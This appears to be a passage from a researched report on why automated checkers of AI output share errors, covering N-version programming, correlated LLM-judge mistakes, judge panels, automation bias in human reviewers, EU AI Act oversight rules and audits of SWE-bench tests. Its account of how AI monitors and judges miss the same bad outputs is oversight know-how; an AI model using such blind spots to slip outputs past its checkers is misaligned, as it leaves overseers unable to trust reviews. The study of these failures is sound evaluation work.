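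Proponents of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent it, and three of his former students argued that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually, with too little testing, on too small a problem. They said their own experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that they could find no evidence that UCLA had tested for this. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion as theirs and whose researchers included one of the critics, John Kelly. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process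 would produce fewer shared faults, though Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to show it.

Voting has some use whichever side is right. The reply reports that groups of three programs, voting by majority, failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

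Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software must be so reliable that no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions of it fail independently. A shop that answers refund requests needs far less reliability, so it can measure how often its checkers fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

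Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 shared failures in total, so at least 416 of those inputs made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages.

Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The remaining trios averaged about 416 failures each, so voting either eliminated failures or did little to reduce them. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame. For an LLM judge, the rubric and the policy document serve as the specification. If a policy says "within 30 days" without saying when the period starts,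 several judges may misread it in the same way.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used existing answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. The average across pairs of models was 60% on HELM, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give about 13%.

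Models agree on wrong answers partly because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But when two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

More accurate models had more errors in common. In the researchers' regression on HELM, agreement was more than 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about two points higher when they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about five points, less than a shared company (nearly seven) or a shared architecture (nearly eight).

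These percentages can't go into the joint-miss formula because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, not how often that happens. A simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint misses. In it, twenty firms each rank job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings were independent.

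Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. If a model gives a wrong answer that the judge would have given too, the judge marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrate more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this effect directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a measure of similarity that does not rise just because two models are both usually right. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. They calculated observed agreement from the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

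Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of hard problems in 14 fields, without seeing the correct answers. The similarity of each judge to each model, and each model's true accuracy, were measured on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, partly because good models resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version.

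Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, because good models will agree on a question whose official answer is wrong. The study covers multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, and it does not establish why the trend exists. If the trend has continued and a company replaces both its checkers with better ones, each will miss fewer errors, but a larger proportion of the errors they still miss may be ones that both miss.

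### What a panel's agreement is worth

Research from 2026 measures the correlation between judges more directly. When k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the average of their votes is only as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. More judges with the same correlation would hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better ratio with ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51.

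In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. The expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one if their errors were independent. If the judges gave the same wrong answer as each other on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The true rate is probably no higher than that, because some of the labels they contradicted may be wrong.

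How a panel combines its votes also matters. In the earlier example, each checker misses 73% of the 500 subtle errors and 3% of the 4,500 easier ones, for a total of 500. A majority vote of three misses about 422, and a majority vote of nine misses about 467. Voting removes nearly all the misses on easy errors but makes misses more likely on errors that most checkers tend to overlook, so nearly all the errors that a panel of nine misses are subtle ones.

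If the company instead has the panel flag an output whenever any one of the nine checkers does, only about 29 bad outputs get through. But if each checker wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, independently of the others, the panel would wrongly flag about 165,000 good outputs a day.

### Making checkers less alike

The simplest remedy is to choose models from different developers, which the evidence supports, though the benefit is modest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At the company's 10% miss rate, lowering the correlation from 0.38 to 0.24 would reduce the number of bad outputs that get past both checkers from about 221 to 158. If the checkers' errors were independent, the number would be 50.

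Some pairs of checkers share more mistakes than others, so several pairs are worth testing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation ranged from 0.16 for the least similar pair of judges to 0.60 for the most similar. If the same values applied to the company's bad outputs, about 122 would get past the least similar pair and about 321 past the most similar.

Another common remedy is to have the model check its work in a fresh session, without the reasoning that produced the draft. This should help when that reasoning would mislead the checker. For example, a checker that read the AI system's reasoning "the customer says last week, so the order qualifies" might accept it. But a fresh session uses the same trained model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and usually the same documents. The seed result suggests that errors would stay highly correlated, since even two separately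 trained copies of a model shared many errors. Repeating the check doesn't solve this either, because a judge can be biased and still give nearly the same verdicts every time, as Qwen 3 8B did.

Giving checkers different evidence probably does more to prevent shared mistakes than giving them different models. In the refund case, ten judges from ten developers would all approve the false delivery date, because none of them has the delivery record. A QA agent that can read the record would catch the error, even if it ran on the same model as one of the judges. A fixed rule that compares the refund with the purchase price and a judge that reads for tone are also likely to fail on different outputs. They can still make the same mistake if they both rely on a database that is wrong.

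A panel can also give more weight to the judges that are likely to be right about a particular output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the bank Wells Fargo developed such a system, Jury-on-Demand, in *Who Judges the Judge?*. They trained a statistical model for each of ten judges to predict, from features of the text such as its length and topic, whether that judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

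Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges afresh for each text, was tested on scoring whether an answer was supported by the documents an AI system had retrieved. Agreement with human rankings was measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated ones. Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68 and the best single judge 0.63, while a plain average of all ten judges did worse than either, at 0.58. Fixed weights fitted to human scores reached 0.65, so choosing judges afresh accounted for only part of Jury-on-Demand's gain.

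Jury-on-Demand can't correct an error that all its judges make, because no weighting of their scores removes it. All ten judges did worse on longer answers, and so did the jury. The system also needs human scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. When the jury failed, the predicted reliability of even its best members tended to be lower, so a low prediction could be a reason to send the case to a person.

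### Escalating doubtful cases

Many companies would rather not have a person read everything that either checker flags, so they might reject outputs that both flag, send those that both pass, and escalate only the disagreements. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, reviewers would see the 450 bad outputs a day on which the checkers disagreed. The 275 that both missed would go straight to customers, even if reviewers resolved every disagreement correctly.

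Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, make the same point about panels. A common measure of uncertainty, vote entropy, is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong. They propose a risk score that needs no human labels and combines three warning signs:

- **Ambiguity.** The panel as a whole has no clear preference between two answers.
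- **Mismatch.** A judge's stated probabilities differ from what the other judges' responses would predict, or the judge is itself unsure.
- **Sensitivity.** The judges' preferences shift when the researchers swap the answers or change the rubric.

The last sign can expose a unanimous mistake. In one comparison of chatbot answers, every judge chose the answer that the human rater had rejected. Despite their agreement, the risk score was 0.967 out of 1 because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

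Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% when the researchers selected the half using the best of four simpler measures. A company using the risk scores this way would have to send half its cases to people, and about one in seven of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. Some verdicts counted as wrong reflect differences of taste, because the labels for chatbot answers record which answer a person preferred.

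Ba and colleagues also compared verdicts with exactly the same pattern of votes, where counting disagreements cannot distinguish them. Given one wrong verdict and one right one, their score ranked the wrong one as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That helps in deciding what to read first, but it leaves many confident mistakes near the bottom of the list. The researchers warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias. In the coffee grinder example, every judge would confidently accept "last week", in any order and under a stricter rubric, so the risk score would be low.

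To find shared misses, people have to read some outputs that every checker passed. But these misses are rare. If the company's two checkers have a correlation of 0.5 for misses and for false alarms, a random sample of 10,000 outputs that both passed would contain about three bad ones and take 500 hours to read.

Running both checkers on outputs that the company already knows are bad takes much less work. With 400 such outputs and a 10% miss rate for each checker, about four would get past both checkers if their misses were independent, and about 22 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. An afternoon's test is enough to detect a difference that large. The test will probably undercount shared misses, because it includes only errors that somebody found, and the errors that every checker misses are the least likely to have been found.

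## Experiments on people who review with a checker's help

When checkers disagree, or return "unable to verify", most companies hand the output to a human reviewer. The reviewer usually sees the checkers' results, which may sway the reviewer's judgement. Psychologists first described this effect, called automation bias, in aircraft cockpits. A reviewer may act on a wrong flag, or miss an error because the software didn't flag it. *Black Box Warning*, a medical review, cites a study in which clinicians accepted software's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

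To measure automation bias, experimenters give reviewers machine advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and compare their accuracy with that of unaided reviewers on the same cases. Suppose the checker is right on a share a of the cases. If its advice raises reviewers' accuracy by g points on those cases and lowers it by l points on the rest, their overall accuracy changes by

a × g − (1 − a) × l.

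The advice helps overall only if a, the share of advice that is right, is greater than l/(g + l), where g is the average gain from right advice and l is the average loss from wrong advice. At the invented company, only 18% of flags are right, so telling reviewers "the checker thinks this is bad" would have to help about 4.6 times as much when right as it hurts when wrong.

### Doctors given wrong advice

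Several medical experiments had no group that worked unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences show how closely the radiologists followed the suggestions, but not how well they would have done without them.

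In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

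*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three reviewers scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

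The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse results than right advice, even for trained doctors who choose when to consult it, but it can't show that they would have done better with no advice. A doctor who scored 73% with the flawed set might have scored only 70% alone, in which case the advice still helped.

### What to show a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison. The team, at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The team also built an AI checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict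 as the checker's confidence.

They then recruited people online who had no particular skill in fact-checking and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the checker's work, from search results alone to the full explanation with verdicts and confidence. One of these groups saw two explanations for opposite verdicts, as in a debate.

The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. The checker was right on 60.5% of these.

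| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 69.8% |

People who saw the verdicts with the reasoning benefited most from the checker when it was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, so their overall accuracy barely improved. This happened even when the confidence score was added, and even though everyone who saw the checker's work had read several warnings that it could mislead them. The debate and the bare search results caused no detectable over-reliance, but they didn't help either.

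Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and the evidence for that gain is modest (p = 0.023). With nine forms of help compared against one baseline, chance alone could produce at least one result this strong up to about one time in five. The evidence that verdicts with reasoning did harm is much stronger (p < 0.001).

Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this did not fix over-reliance. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Practice had a larger effect. In a later round, unaided individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations then gave no significant benefit on the 280 hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less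 accurate than those working alone. A company that tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues also tested having the checker decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. The checker alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right on 71.3% and the checker on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

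That gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. People rated each of the 280 sentences about 5.5 times, which comes to roughly 1,540 ratings, or about 61 hours of work at the average pace. Each additional correct verdict therefore took about two hours. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results for, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

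When the people deciding the 280 sentences could see quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from practice, because this round took place later and was open to people from the earlier ones. In the last round, a combination with practised but unaided people reached 90.3%.

Later experiments had less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so no way of dividing the work between them could have improved on the AI by more than that.

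Combining people's judgments with a model's had more room to improve accuracy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 416 people gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Majority votes of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

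No method came close to that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or AI answers alone, whichever were more accurate. The models' confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

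Jain and colleagues may have gotten a better result because their checker had a more informative confidence score and handled only one kind of task. Shi and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%. A company can find out fairly cheaply which result applies to its own checker by having people label a few hundred low-confidence outputs without seeing the checker's verdict. If the people aren't more accurate than the checker on those outputs, sending them such cases adds cost without improving accuracy.

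Giving people AI help made the combination harder. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. The formula above turns these figures into a net loss of 0.8 points, which matches the observed fall in overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%. Sonnet would have had to be right on about 69% of items for this kind of help to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

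The other version, in which Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but people's accuracy where Gemini was wrong still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Average accuracy hides this drop, which matters most to a company because it employs reviewers to catch what the checker missed. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between aided and unaided people are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

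### Programmers whose code has passed its checks

The checking software that programmers rely on often passes code without explaining why. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants could hand in their code only after it passed a set of automated checks. The experimenters told them that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in two.

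Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it does not show that slower reviewing would have caught more defects.

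A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but 11 tasks from six people are very weak evidence. Participants also did better in the second half of the experiment, fixing 51% of hidden defects compared with 28% in the first. They had just seen how their first three solutions performed, which may have helped, but practice may also have contributed.

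Every task had automated checks, so the experiment does not establish that a passing result caused people to miss defects. Some defects were hard to find. Still, a company should not assume that a programmer's confident approval adds much to a passing test.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code seems to make little difference. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with planted faults, reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but did not scrutinise it more closely. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) randomly varied whether code snippets carried a note about AI assistance, and found that the note did not bias reviewers, although the author's seniority did.

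### When errors are rare

A long-standing concern in automation research is that people who monitor a reliable machine stop watching closely. In early laboratory studies of vigilance, people looked for brief signals and missed them more often when they were rare. Unlike those signals, a document stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes about medical scans, but people miss rare targets in still images too.

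Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target. The effect also occurs among experts and outside the laboratory. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when 1% of cases had one but found the same cancers when half did.

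If the invented company's reviewers also missed 30% of bad outputs, its estimate of the base rate from a random sample would be about 30% too low. Reviewers who read flagged outputs should miss a smaller share, since 18% of those outputs are bad, and this is an easily overlooked benefit of automated checkers. Auditing the outputs that passed would be hardest, since only about one in 2,000 of them is bad.

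These figures may not apply to text, and experiments have not yet clearly shown the effect in people reviewing AI outputs. The flawed advice contained errors in half of the doctors' cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got defective code in two thirds of their tasks. Neither experiment varied the error rate. A realistic test would be expensive, because at a base rate of 0.5% and three minutes per output, a participant would need ten hours, on average, to reach one bad output. It seems likely that people read less carefully when they expect good outputs, but there isn't enough evidence yet to estimate how much less.

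Attempts to stop people missing rare targets in image search have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. A company could copy this by starting each shift with a few known bad outputs and telling reviewers which ones they missed. Just planting errors in the queue may help less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting such cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read every scan.

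### Judging first, and other remedies

If a machine's verdict influences the reviewer, the company could hide it until the reviewer has decided. Kunar tested this order with students who searched mammograms for cancer. A tenth of the mammograms contained one. Of every 100 images with a cancer, software drew a box around the cancer in 60, drew it in the wrong place in 20, and drew no box in 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

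Students missed fewer cancers when they searched first and then saw the software's marks than when the marks appeared from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. But when seeing the marks was optional, they asked for them in only 34% of trials, so the second look has to be compulsory. However, Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of the image on their first look when they knew software would check it afterwards.

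The order may matter less for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Another approach is to tell reviewers when to be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

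The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark score. It may also overstate how much the light would help in practice, because the errors were planted. If ChatGPT made a mistake that the other models shared, the light could turn green and make the doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

Giving reviewers more explanation does not reliably make them more accurate. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

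For the shop's refund reply, the best-supported design would show the reviewer the order record, the refund policy and the missing delivery date, but hide the checkers' three passes until she had recorded her own decision. This would probably take longer than three minutes, and the shop would lose some of the benefit of correct verdicts. The design makes most sense for escalated cases, where the checkers are least reliable.

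### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some organisations to take automation bias into account. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's refund replies would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the article, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

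- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

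Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the annotated text in *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products already subject to EU safety law.

Awareness of automation bias alone is unlikely to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and the participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment received repeated warnings, yet both groups followed wrong advice. The training and warnings may still have helped somewhat, since neither experiment had a comparison group without them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

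Regulators will also have trouble checking compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that a practical test would be to give overseers cases in which some of the system's outputs are known to be wrong, and compare how many errors they catch with and without seeing the system's verdict.

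## Expert re-examination of automated test results

A deterministic test that misjudges an output will misjudge it every time, even though its repeatability makes it look safer than an LLM judge or a tired reviewer. To find out how often this happens, experts have to re-examine the outputs and make their own judgments. They have done this most thoroughly for AI coding benchmarks.

The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should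 still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken other features. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue. The original programmers wrote them to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for every other fix that would have worked.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI tried to remove over-strict tests in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was about 81% and progress had slowed, so the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

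OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one issue was a request for a diagramming tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working patch that named the function differently failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One issue described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

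The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked these because a strong model kept failing them, and over-strict tests are one reason a model keeps failing. The share for the full benchmark is at least 16.4% (82 of 500), which would be the figure if all 362 unaudited tasks were sound.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to estimate the share of tasks in the full SWE-bench Verified set that have over-strict tests. The judges were given each issue and its tests, and flagged the task if both judged that the tests could reject a reasonable, correct fix. On tasks with known answers, mostly from earlier human audits, the pair flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. Adjusting for the judges' error rates with the Rogan–Gladen correction hardly changes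 this figure, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. However, the tasks with known answers were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen the disputed requirements, then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets some bad patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were actually correct. If every patch that passed the loosened disputed tests was correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

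In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true number could be higher.

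Some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark. The scores also imply that models pass many broken tasks. OpenAI gives a pass rate of 80.3% for frontier models, but if 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score only 65.9%. The models must therefore be passing broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark, or about 8% using the lower count of broken tasks.

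Some of those passes probably come from weak tests and others from memorization. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A pass on an over-strict test may therefore indicate that the answer was in the model's training data.

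A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure for broken tasks, because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass.

When a model's output conflicts with a test result, even the people who built the test tend to trust the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 faults that researchers found in their own checkers while building a test suite. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. Twenty-four of the faults caused wrong rejections, and two caused wrong acceptances.

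### Patches that pass but should not

An audit that covers only failures cannot find faulty outputs that passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which re-examined 150 failed runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software, acknowledges this limit. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, instead examined outputs that had passed.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The published counts suggest that 265 of these had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project and gave a reason if they wouldn't. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

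Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and between about a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness, and concluded that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

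That adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with one error rate set to zero. It allows for maintainers who reject good patches but assumes they never accept bad ones. If they sometimes do, the true share of AI patches worth merging is lower than METR's figure. The 68% is also uncertain. With 47 patches, the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

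Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which are faults that the benchmark's tests are not meant to catch. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those by Anthropic's models. METR does not regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

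In METR's small check of failed patches, the maintainers looked at 31 patches on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. In addition, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's check could find only cases where they had done so.

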